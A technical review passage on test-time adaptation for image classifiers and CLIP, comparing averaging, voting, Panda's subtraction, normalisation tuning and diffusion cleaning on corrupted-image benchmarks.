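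Niu and colleagues also found that MEMO helps some networks more than others. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, MEMO raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 24.0%. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which has no stored training statistics to correct, improved only from 30.6% to 31.3%. This is consistent with the first table, although the two networks differ in more than their normalisation.

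MEMO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a vision transformer without batch normalisation, from 29.9% to 39.1%. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on images with Gaussian noise, but also by 10.3 points on images with changed brightness, the corruption that did the least damage. MEMO may therefore have improved this network in general rather than specifically removing the effects of corruption.

### Does averaging help more on corrupted images than on clean ones?

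Zhang and colleagues report that plain averaging lowered ResNet-26's average error on CIFAR-10-C from 22.5% to 19.9%, compared with 19.6% for MEMO. But averaging also lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the gain on corrupted images doesn't by itself show that averaging counteracts corruption.

Their results for each corruption let us separate the two. The table gives the mean error in percent over the 15 corruptions at each severity.

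| Severity | Unadapted | Plain averaging | MEMO | Share of errors removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 18% |
| 2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 7% |

At severity 5, corruption adds 23.5 points to the error of the unadapted network and 23.1 points to the error with averaging, so averaging offsets only 0.4 points of the increase. At severity 3, it offsets 1.1 of 12.3 points. The share of errors that averaging removes shrinks steadily as the corruption gets stronger, as one would expect if the views share an error that grows with severity.

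The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. At severity 5, averaging lowered the error for 11 corruptions and raised it for four:

| Corruption | Unadapted | Plain averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Impulse noise | 50.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| JPEG compression | 28.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1 | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| Motion blur | 24.5 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
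| Zoom blur | 24.1 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Low contrast | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.3 |

At this severity, MEMO did worse than the unadapted network on three kinds of blur, although Zhang and colleagues write that it improves on that network for every type of corruption. It avoided the harm that averaging caused on low-contrast images.

At low severity, averaging didn't hurt accuracy on blurred or low-contrast images. On defocus blur, it lowered the error from 9.2% to 7.3% at severity 1 but raised it from 24.1% to 28.3% at severity 5. One possible explanation, still untested, is that a strongly blurred image of 32 by 32 pixels has so little detail left that AugMix operations such as posterizing remove what the network still needs.

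### How do the methods for CLIP perform?

Huang and colleagues tested TPT, MTA, ZERO and TPS on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 64 views made with AugMix. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the corruptions in each of the benchmark's four groups.

| Method | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 66.72 | 25.51 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
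| TPT | 68.85 | 25.55 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.5 | 26.0 |
| MTA | 69.02 | 25.42 | 9.1 | 21.6 | 40.4 | 26.5 |
| ZERO | 68.94 | 22.95 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| TPS | 70.29 | 27.43 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 41.2 | 30.4 |

TPS, TPT, MTA and ZERO each raise CLIP's accuracy by two to four points on clean ImageNet, but only TPS raises it by more than a tenth of a point on ImageNet-C. Unadapted CLIP loses 41.2 points of accuracy under corruption. The loss is 42.9 points with TPS, 43.3 with TPT, 43.6 with MTA and 46.0 with ZERO, so none of the methods makes CLIP less sensitive to corruption.

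TPT's average accuracy is almost the same as unadapted CLIP's because its losses on noise offset its gains on the other corruptions. It improved accuracy on all 12 corruptions other than noise, by 1.1 points on average, and lowered it on the three kinds of noise by 4.2 points. TPS also gained on those 12 and lost on all three kinds of noise. ZERO lost accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions.

The next table shows some of the individual corruptions:

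| Corruption | CLIP | TPT | MTA | ZERO | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.25 | 8.86 | 9.20 | 3.78 | 11.04 |
| Defocus blur | 24.23 | 24.50 | 23.92 | 20.32 | 24.42 |
| Fog | 37.60 | 38.74 | 38.70 | 36.58 | 39.61 |
| Low contrast | 17.09 | 19.40 | 20.74 | 23.46 | 29.84 |
| Elastic distortion | 13.43 | 14.25 | 14.63 | 15.01 | 17.05 |
| Pixelation | 33.04 | 35.35 | 35.38 | 35.26 | 38.70 |

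On images with Gaussian noise, ZERO's accuracy is less than a third of what CLIP achieves without extra views. On low-contrast images, its accuracy is 6.4 points higher than CLIP's. The opposite happened with ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C, where averaging helped with noise and hurt with low contrast.

### Why do the views make noise worse for CLIP?

*BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) independently confirms the loss on noise. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise fell from 11.18% to 8.48% with TPT and to 9.18% with VTE, Döbler and colleagues' method of averaging the image vectors of the confident views.

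The image encoder is part of the explanation. *Mint* (2025) attributes CLIP's poor performance on corrupted images to the encoder picking up patterns from the corruption, which dilute the information about the class. TPT, TPS, MTA, ZERO and VTE all leave this encoder unchanged and pass every view through it. Changing the text side doesn't seem to make up for this. Maharana and colleagues tried several relevant handwritten prompts and found little difference in accuracy on corrupted images.

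The unchanged encoder explains why the methods don't help with noise, but not why they do worse than CLIP on the original image. Voting can lower accuracy when noise favours the same wrong class in many views. Suppose that CLIP answers "jellyfish" on 40% of noisy views, whatever the photograph shows, gives the correct class on another 13%, and scatters its remaining answers over many classes. If 19 such views vote independently, the correct class gets more votes than jellyfish only about 3% of the time, whereas a single view is right 13% of the time.

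Results from Deng and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested ZERO with CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have the same image size and corruption procedure. On impulse noise, ZERO raised accuracy from 43.1% to 48.6% with 10 classes but lowered it from 17.6% to 12.0% with 100 classes. The correct class is more likely to win a vote when CLIP already predicts it often. ResNet-26, which gained from averaging on noisy images, also classified about half of them correctly without averaging.

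Low accuracy alone doesn't make voting harmful, though. CLIP's accuracy is about the same on elastic distortion (13.43%) as on Gaussian noise (13.25%), yet ZERO improves accuracy on elastic distortion. This may be because noise pushes predictions for many images towards the same few classes, while elastic distortion scatters the errors. Huang and colleagues report accuracies but not which wrong classes CLIP chose, so we can't tell from their results whether this explanation is right.

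The confidence filter may also contribute. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that CLIP trained to reduce entropy is highly confident even in wrong predictions on corrupted images. This evidence is indirect because ZERO doesn't train CLIP, but if unadapted CLIP does the same on noisy views, the filter will keep some views that CLIP misclassifies. Testing ZERO on noisy images with and without the filter would show how much harm the filter does.

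### Why does low contrast improve?

AugMix may partly undo low contrast. It leaves out the operation that sets contrast directly, but its usual list includes autocontrast and equalisation, which spread brightness values over a wider range. If one of these operations makes the object visible again, CLIP may become more confident about that view, and the filter would select it. The gain would come from finding a view with less corruption, not from cancelling errors between views.

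No study has tested this conjecture directly, but several results are relevant. Deng and colleagues, who also used AugMix, found that ZERO raised accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-100-C images from 29.3% to 44.0%, while TPT raised it only to 31.1%. This makes sense if the important change is in the views, because ZERO predicts from the selected views, whereas TPT predicts from the original image.

In the comparison by Maharana and colleagues, low contrast didn't improve. The table shows accuracy in percent with CLIP ViT-B/16:

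| Benchmark, low contrast only | Unadapted CLIP | TPT | VTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 62.36 | 62.04 | 57.24 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 34.58 | 33.26 | 30.04 |
| ImageNet-C | 17.20 | 16.54 | 16.14 |

If the views were plain crops and flips, as in TPT's original ImageNet experiments, these results support the conjecture, because a crop of a low-contrast photograph still has low contrast.

Averaging AugMix views raised ResNet-26's error on low contrast, which seems to count against this explanation. But plain averaging keeps every view, so a few with restored contrast would have little influence. The simplest test would be to run ZERO on low-contrast images with autocontrast and equalisation removed from AugMix.

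### Does averaging reduce prediction bias?

Deng and colleagues measure prediction bias by comparing how often each class occurs with how much probability the model gives it. Let $q_c$ be the share of test images that belong to class $c$, and let $p_c$ be the model's probability for that class, averaged over all test images. The bias is the L1 distance between the two:

$$L_1(p, q) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |p_c - q_c|$$

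In CIFAR-10-C, each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. If a model gives frog an average probability of 28% and every other class 8%, the distance is 0.18 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.36. The distance is zero for a model without bias and at most 2 for any model.

Deng and colleagues applied this measure to CLIP ViT-B/32. The distance was considerably larger on corrupted images than on clean CIFAR-10. Averaging over confident views reduced the distance for four of the 15 corruptions and increased it for the other 11. They cite these increases as evidence that averaging can strengthen the bias.

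The measure uses probabilities, so it can increase when a model becomes more confident without changing any answer. Suppose half of the photographs show dogs and half show foxes, and the model gives dog a probability of 0.6 on all of them. The distance is 0.2. If the probability rises to 0.9, the distance rises to 0.8, although the model still classifies every photograph as a dog. Selecting confident views tends to raise confidence, so this may explain part of the increase on the 11 corruptions. Counting how often the model predicts each class would avoid the problem. Deng and colleagues show such counts for CLIP with and without their own method, Panda, but not for averaging.

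Averaging didn't bring the predictions close to the true class proportions, and it moved them closer for only a minority of corruptions.

### Can accuracy rise while bias remains?

Averaging can improve accuracy while making prediction bias worse. Suppose a test set has 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of foxes, and corruption makes the model favour "dog". It labels 35 of the dogs and 30 of the foxes as dogs, so it is right on 55 photographs and answers "dog" 65 times. If averaging corrects 13 of the mistakes on dogs but none on foxes, the model is right on 68 photographs but answers "dog" 78 times. Counting each answer as a probability of one, the distance increases from 0.30 to 0.56.

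Deng and colleagues found that averaging can improve accuracy despite the bias, but not reliably. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 15 corruptions at severity 5, using CLIP ViT-B/32 for the CIFAR datasets and ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| TPT | 62.2 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| ZERO | 63.2 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
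| TPS | 63.7 | 33.1 | 25.1 |

All three methods gain at least three points on CIFAR-10-C. On the benchmarks with 100 and 1,000 classes, the largest gain is 1.3 points, and ZERO loses 2.3 points on CIFAR-100-C.

Maharana and colleagues found a similar pattern with ViT-B/16. TPT gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and about 0.4 each on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. VTE gained 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, lost 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and gained 1.1 on ImageNet-C. A good result on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on a task with many classes.

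### Why do two studies disagree about ZERO?

Deng and colleagues report an accuracy of 24.6% for ZERO on ImageNet-C, compared with 22.95% in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, TTABC. The gap is wider relative to unadapted CLIP, which scored lower in the first study. ZERO was 0.1 points more accurate than CLIP in that study but 2.6 points less accurate in TTABC.

ZERO lost 5.8 points on Gaussian noise in Deng and colleagues' study and 9.5 in TTABC, by Huang and colleagues. Both studies used CLIP ViT-B/16, severity 5, the prompt "a photo of a" and 63 AugMix views plus the original. They differ most clearly in the confidence filter, where Deng and colleagues kept the most confident 10% of the views, or six votes, and Huang and colleagues kept 30%, or 19 votes, as in ZERO's original setting. With fewer votes, a wrong class that is only somewhat more common than the correct one is less likely to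 get the most votes, which could limit the damage on noise.

The stricter filter may also select better views. On low-contrast images, ZERO reached 27.5% with six votes and 23.46% with 19, which is consistent with only a few views having their contrast restored. Neither study ran ZERO on ImageNet-C with both filters, so the filter is the most likely cause but not a confirmed one.

The two baselines differ, which suggests that the studies also used different images or prepared them differently. Maharana and colleagues measured 24.51% for unadapted CLIP, close to Deng and colleagues' 24.5%. Maharana and colleagues' accuracies for CLIP, TPT and VTE on individual corruptions are all multiples of 0.02 points, as they would be with 5,000 images per corruption instead of the full 50,000. If Deng and colleagues used a similar subset, that could explain the lower baseline, but probably not why ZERO's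 effect changed from harmful to neutral.

TPS also gained more over CLIP in TTABC (1.9 points) than in Deng and colleagues' tests (0.6 points). The studies used different optimisers and learning rates, but much of the larger gain probably comes from starting TPS with GPT-4 descriptions in TTABC, whereas Deng and colleagues used the plain prompt.

### Which results hold for other models?

Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 11.26%, but the methods ranked in the same order as with ViT-B/16. TPS reached 12.81%, TPT 11.66%, MTA 11.20% and ZERO 10.40%.

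With a much larger encoder, ViT-L/14, the views were somewhat more useful. Maharana and colleagues report these mean accuracies in percent:

| Benchmark | Unadapted CLIP | TPT | VTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 75.84 | 77.75 | 75.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 47.82 | 49.62 | 48.53 |
| ImageNet-C | 39.55 | 40.96 | 40.55 |

TPT gained 1.4 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 0.4 for ViT-B/16. But switching from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 without augmented views raised accuracy by 15 points.

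The most consistent result is a drop in CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C noise. With ViT-B/16, TPT lowered it in all three comparisons, and ZERO and TPS lowered it in both studies that tested them. Accuracy rose in some tests with other models or benchmarks. MEMO, which updates the image network, raised ViT-Base's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 9.4% to 21.6%, and VTE raised CLIP's from 37.92% to 42.42% on CIFAR-10-C.

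Results for low contrast vary even with the same version of CLIP, probably because the studies made and selected their views differently. CLIP's prediction on the original image is safer than ZERO's vote when the photograph is grainy and there are many classes to choose from. The vote may be better for a washed-out photograph, as long as some of the views restore the contrast.

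## What reduces corruption effects better, and under what conditions?

The largest gains come from methods that recalibrate the image encoder on a stream of test images with the same type of corruption. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark on ImageNet-C, the best of these methods raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for TPS. Panda subtracts an estimate of the corruption's effect from each image vector, but it also needs a batch of images. Diffusion models can clean a single image before classification.

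### How Panda subtracts the corruption

Panda uses negative augmentations, which destroy the object but keep the noise or blur. For a batch of $B = 100$ images, the method of Deng and colleagues works as follows:

1. **Cut.** Resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 49 square patches.
2. **Shuffle.** Put all 4,900 patches into one pool and assemble $M = B/10 = 10$ new pictures from random patches, using no patch twice.
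3. **Encode.** Run the image encoder on the originals and the shuffled pictures, which gives the vectors $v_i$ and $n_j$.
4. **Average.** Compute the mean vector of the shuffled pictures:
$$\bar n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_j$$
5. **Subtract.** Remove a share $\beta$ of this mean from every original: $d_i = v_i - \beta\,\bar n$.
6. **Classify.** Choose the class whose prototype $t_c$ has the largest dot product with $d_i$.

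An image assembled from patches of 100 grainy photographs shows no recognizable object but is just as grainy as the originals. With this method, the encoder runs an average of 1.1 times per image, compared with 64 times for methods that create augmented views.

The effect on the class scores is simple:

$$d_i \cdot t_c = v_i \cdot t_c - \beta\,\bar n \cdot t_c$$

The last term is the same for every image in the batch, so Panda lowers each class's score by a fixed amount, which is largest for the classes that the shuffled pictures resemble most. Suppose the dim photograph of the dog has a similarity of 0.262 to dog and 0.264 to fox, and the mean of the shuffled pictures has similarities of 0.20 and 0.21. With $\beta = 0.4$, the scores become 0.182 for dog and 0.180 for fox, so the prediction changes from fox to dog. A photograph of a fox keeps its label if fox led dog by more than 0.004 before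 the subtraction.

This correction directly targets prediction bias. On CIFAR-10-C, Panda brought CLIP's average class probabilities closer to the true class proportions for all 15 corruptions, while averaging confident views did so for only four.

### How much can subtraction gain?

In the earlier model of shared corruption, a feature is the sum of a class signal with variance 1 and a corruption part with variance $s^2$. Deng and colleagues add a third number, $n$, for the shuffled pictures. It has the same variance as the corruption part, a correlation of $r$ with it, and no correlation with the class signal. After the subtraction, the variance of the remaining corruption is

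$$s^2(1 - 2\beta r + \beta^2) = s^2\big(1 - r^2 + (\beta - r)^2\big)$$

Putting its square root in place of $s$ in the accuracy formula gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1 - r^2 + (\beta - r)^2}}$$

The best choice is $\beta = r$. With $s = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, this shrinks the corruption part to 0.6 times its size and raises accuracy from 75% to 82.8%. Averaging unlimited views would leave accuracy at 75%.

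The offset helps only if $\beta$ is between 0 and $2r$. If the shuffled pictures carry little information about the corruption ($r = 0.2$), subtracting with $\beta = 0.8$ lowers accuracy to 72.8%.

The theorem treats $n$ as a separate number for each image, but Panda subtracts the same vector from every image in the batch, so it can remove only the effects of corruption that those images share. Panda can correct much of the shift if noise moves every image vector towards fox by a similar amount, but if noise moves some towards fox and others towards cat, the mean is a poor estimate of any one image's shift.

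### What does Panda achieve on its own?

Deng and colleagues compare Panda with TPT, ZERO and TPS and report a large lead, with 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C. But the scores in that comparison come from Panda combined with Tent, which also trains the encoder on the test images. Their other results separate the two. The table shows mean accuracy in percent at severity 5:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
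|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| ZERO | 63.2 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
| TPS | 63.7 | 33.1 | 25.1 |
| Panda alone | 61.6 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| ZERO with Panda | 64.9 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Tent | 62.8 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Tent with Panda | 71.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 |

On its own, Panda is less accurate than ZERO and TPS on CIFAR-10-C, about equal to TPS on CIFAR-100-C and about one point ahead on ImageNet-C. It also improves accuracy under noise, where the augmented views reduce it. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, Panda raised CLIP's accuracy from 11.2% to 14.6%, while ZERO lowered it to 5.4%.

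Panda improved ZERO by 2.5 points on ImageNet-C, more than the 1.7 points it added to CLIP without augmented views. ZERO's voting over 64 views evidently left some error that Panda's subtraction could reduce.

These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues tried ten values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and dataset and reported the best result. Someone without labels can't choose $\beta$ this way, but Panda improved accuracy over a wide range of values.

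Huang and colleagues found a gain of similar size in TTABC, where Panda reached 26.89% on ImageNet-C, compared with 25.51% for CLIP. Its pattern is almost the reverse of ZERO's:

| Method | Clean ImageNet | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 66.72 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| ZERO | 68.94 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| Panda | 65.86 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 40.1 | 25.7 |

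Panda improves results in every group of corruptions but loses 0.9 points on clean images. Clean images have no corruption to subtract, and their shuffled patches still contain some information about the objects.

TTABC doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, though, because its settings for Panda also update the normalisation layers continuously, which the original method doesn't need. Those updates probably explain why Panda reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 58.15% to 45.16% on clean ImageNet and from 55.94% to 26.43% on the ten fine-grained datasets. BATCLIP, which also tunes normalisation layers but subtracts nothing, reduced accuracy further, to 36.36% and 23.85%.

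### Why normalisation layers suit corruption

A normalisation layer standardises the activations $x$ and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $b$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Batch normalisation computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over many images, whereas the layer normalisation in CLIP's vision transformers computes them separately for each image patch as it passes through the network. Most recent methods for CLIP adjust only $\gamma$ and $b$, which make up about 40,000 of the 86 million parameters in the image encoder of ViT-B/16.

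Huang and colleagues argue that noise, blur and digital damage change an image's low-level statistics, and therefore the activations that the encoder's normalization layers rescale. Adjusting these layers recalibrates the encoder, which a new prompt or prototype can't do.

*Mint* models an image vector as a mixture of a class part, other content such as the background, and a corruption part that grows with severity. CLIP scales the whole vector to length one, so a larger corruption part shrinks the class part. For example, if the squared sizes of the class part and the other content are 1 and 3, the class part makes up 25% of a clean image's squared length. A corruption part with a squared size of 4 lowers that share to 12.5%.

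Under corruption, the average vectors of different classes move closer together. *Mint* measured the spread of these averages in one clean and 75 corrupted settings of CIFAR-100-C and found a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Lowering the scale $\gamma$ in the directions that carry the corruption restores some of the spread. The method does this by pushing apart the averages of the classes that CLIP predicts. In the paper's simplified model, one such step always reduces the weight on corruption features that all the images share.

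### How Tent, SAR and DeYO choose what to learn from

Tent learns from every image in a batch, including those that CLIP misclassifies.

SAR adds three safeguards. It skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, a threshold of 2.76 for 1,000 classes. It looks for parameters around which the loss stays low, so that one noisy update does less damage. It also restores the original model when the average entropy drops so far that collapse is likely.

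DeYO tests whether a confident prediction depends on the object by shuffling the patches of an image and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class falls. In TTABC, DeYO learns from an image only if the drop exceeds 0.3. Suppose CLIP gives fox a probability of 0.80 on a grainy photograph and 0.75 after shuffling. The drop is only 0.05, so the prediction probably comes from the grain, and DeYO skips the image. If the probability of dog falls from 0.80 to 0.20 on another photograph, DeYO learns from that one, whereas entropy alone would treat the two images alike.

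The next table shows accuracy in percent with CLIP ViT-B/16. The first three columns come from Huang and colleagues and the last from Deng and colleagues.

| Method | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | ImageNet-C, TTABC | ImageNet-C, Deng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 | 24.5 |
| TPS | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 | 25.1 |
| Tent | 57.55 | 64.29 | 26.94 | 25.3 |
| BATCLIP | 57.46 | 64.10 | 30.91 | 25.6 |
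| SAR | 57.47 | 63.93 | 31.62 | 31.8 |
| Tent with Panda | 57.77 | 64.49 | 31.78 | 28.2 |
| DeYO | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 | 29.0 |

Methods that tune normalisation layers gain more than TPS on corrupted images, although on natural shifts they gain less than a point and TPS gains almost six. Choosing the images to adapt on more carefully matters more than changing more parameters, since SAR and DeYO tune the same kind of layer as Tent but score 4.7 and 8.0 points higher in TTABC.

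The best method differs between the two studies. DeYO leads by more than three points in TTABC but trails SAR in the other study, where it fell to 2.4% on elastic distortion, below unadapted CLIP's 12.7%. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for DeYO, ten times the rate in TTABC, which may have caused this drop. SAR's result is more dependable, at about 32% in both studies.

Tent gains a little accuracy on average but collapses on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on these images rose slightly at first and then fell as the stream went on. Overall it was 27.5%, compared with 35.5% for unadapted CLIP. Adding Panda kept the bias low throughout the stream, which explains how Panda can add 8.3 points to Tent on CIFAR-10-C but only 2.6 to CLIP without training.

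### What if the corruptions are mixed or the batches small?

The usual test favours methods that learn from a stream, because it handles each corruption separately, whereas in practice a model isn't told when the corruption changes. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats each corruption as a separate stream, always at severity 5, with one update per batch of 64 images. In its main evaluation, *CAMA* also resets the model whenever the corruption changes.

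Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, tested Tent under harder conditions. They combined all 15 corruptions in one long stream, either one after another or mixed, and varied the batch size and the order of the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and two newer networks with layer normalisation:

| Method and stream | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
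|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| Tent, batches of 64, one corruption after another | 7.6 | 43.3 | 48.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64, mixed corruptions | 3.9 | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Tent, batches of 64, mixed corruptions, sorted by class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Tent, one image at a time, mixed corruptions | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Mixing the corruptions did not harm the two newer networks when the batches were large and the classes well mixed. All three networks failed when the images were sorted by class or processed one at a time. The table supports the conclusion that Tent needs varied batches and a suitable network, which is narrower than Gao and colleagues' claim that Tent fails in realistic conditions.

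Adapting batch normalisation statistics requires test images that share a corruption. When Gao and colleagues computed one set of statistics over all the corruptions, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 10.3%. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.5 on clean images, 2.2 on noisy ones and −1.2 on foggy ones, an equal mixture of noisy and foggy images also has a mean of 0.5. The layer therefore corrects neither shift, and the mixture's larger variance makes it shrink all the activations too much.

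Panda should have a similar weakness when a batch mixes corruptions, because the shuffled pictures then contain patches with noise, blur and fog, and their mean correlates less with the corruption of any one image. A batch with only dogs would cause a different problem, because the shuffled pictures would be full of fur and the subtraction would remove evidence for "dog". Deng and colleagues didn't test mixed corruptions, but they varied the batch size, and Tent with Panda kept a large lead over Tent alone at every size they tried.

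Small batches are difficult for any method that compares classes. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, most classes that appear in a batch appear only once, so their averages each come from a single image. *Mint* keeps running averages of the class vectors and the gradient over all the images so far. This allows very small batches, but it still needs a stream of images to build up the averages.

*CAMA* addresses the collapse itself. If every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the mean entropy. Lowering $L$ to 0.1 therefore pushes the average for that class above 90%, whatever the images show. CAMA instead maximises

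$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the $B$ images in the batch. MEMO lowers the entropy of an average because its views all show one object. CAMA raises it because different images should show different objects.

If corruption makes all the predictions nearly identical, $I$ is close to zero and gives no guidance. CAMA therefore also pulls the average prediction towards class proportions estimated from the first few batches before training. The estimate uses only the model's ranking of the classes for each image, because the probabilities would exaggerate the bias.

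*CAMA* reports the best accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of seven models and three corruption benchmarks. It also did best on mixed streams and on streams without resets. Mixed corruption thus hinders current methods less than a lack of variety in the stream does.

### Cleaning each picture with a diffusion model

Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), the method of Gao and colleagues, changes the image and leaves the classifier alone. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DDA uses one trained on ImageNet:

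1. **Add noise.** Cover the damaged photograph with Gaussian noise, which hides part of the original corruption.
2. **Remove it gradually.** At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like an ordinary ImageNet photograph.
3. **Stay close to the original.** After each step, adjust the picture so that a coarse, low-resolution version of it still matches that of the input.
4. **Classify both.** Average the classifier's probabilities for the input and the cleaned picture.

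Adding too little noise leaves the corruption in place, and adding too much erases the dog along with the grain. The third step preserves the dog's outline, but DDA also tends to preserve fog and low contrast, because they survive in a coarse version of the picture. Using the cleaned pictures alone caused large losses on these two corruptions, which averaging with the original prevented.

DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 0.7 seconds for MEMO. A faster sampling procedure cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

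Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, made cleaning much faster. Their method, Decorruptor, starts from Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. They trained it on pairs of clean and artificially damaged pictures with the instruction "Clean the image", then distilled it into a model that needs only four steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with times on an L40 GPU:

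| Network | Unadapted | MEMO | DDA | Decorruptor, 4 copies | Decorruptor, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 29.5 | 40.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 37.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| Seconds per image | – | 0.41 | 19.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

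With four copies, Decorruptor is about as accurate as DDA on the newer networks and more than 100 times faster. It is also faster than MEMO, which lowered accuracy on three of the five networks.

Averaging helps again once a diffusion model has cleaned the image. With ResNet-50, one cleaned copy gave 27.5% accuracy and averaging over four gave 32.8%. Each run of the diffusion model starts from different random noise and repairs the photograph differently, so the errors are less correlated across copies than across crops of the damaged original.

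Decorruptor's results on this benchmark may be slightly inflated, because some of its training images were made with a set of alterations that normally includes blur and contrast changes, so these corruptions are not entirely new to it. But on a second benchmark with ten other corruptions, it reached 47.1% with ResNet-50, compared with 29.4% for DDA and 25.8% for the unadapted network.

When a suitable stream of test images is available, learning from it works better than cleaning the images. Oh and colleagues report accuracy of 43.0% for Tent and 48.6% for DeYO, probably with ResNet-50, their standard network. Adding images cleaned by a slower version of Decorruptor raised these to 45.5% and 49.5%, so the two approaches partly complement each other.

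The later *SteeringTTA* (2025) guides the cleaning differently, using the classifier's own predictions to steer the diffusion model towards images the classifier can label confidently. This can reinforce errors. If noise leads the classifier to mistake the subject for a fox, the diffusion model may make it look more like one.

### What is left for someone with a single image?

Tent, SAR and DeYO can't be used as designed on a single noisy image, and most of the rationale for Panda, which shuffles patches across a batch, no longer applies. Deng and colleagues tried shuffling patches within each image instead, and the results were clearly worse. The 49 patches of a dog photograph still contain the dog's fur and colours, so subtracting the vector computed from them removes some of the evidence for the dog along with the noise.

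A few more photographs might be enough to avoid this. Panda needs no labels, and the extra photographs don't have to show dogs. Ten taken with the same camera in the same dim room would provide 490 patches with similar grain, enough for one shuffled picture, and the process would take 11 encodings. This is untested, since published results use much larger collections with identical corruption settings.

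When only one photograph is available, the evidence is strongest for cleaning it. Decorruptor with four copies improved all five networks by 3 to 14 points, and the weakest network gained the most. However, these networks were trained on ImageNet, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues tested CLIP. A diffusion model can also invent details or remove real ones, a good reason to keep the original image in the average.

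A simpler kind of cleaning uses the Fourier transform, which separates an image into amplitudes (how strong each level of detail is) and phases (where the edges lie). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that replace the amplitudes of a test image with those of training images and keep its phases. These methods don't need a diffusion model, but they need information about the training images.

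With CLIP, the surest improvement for a single photograph is still a larger encoder, such as ViT-L/14.
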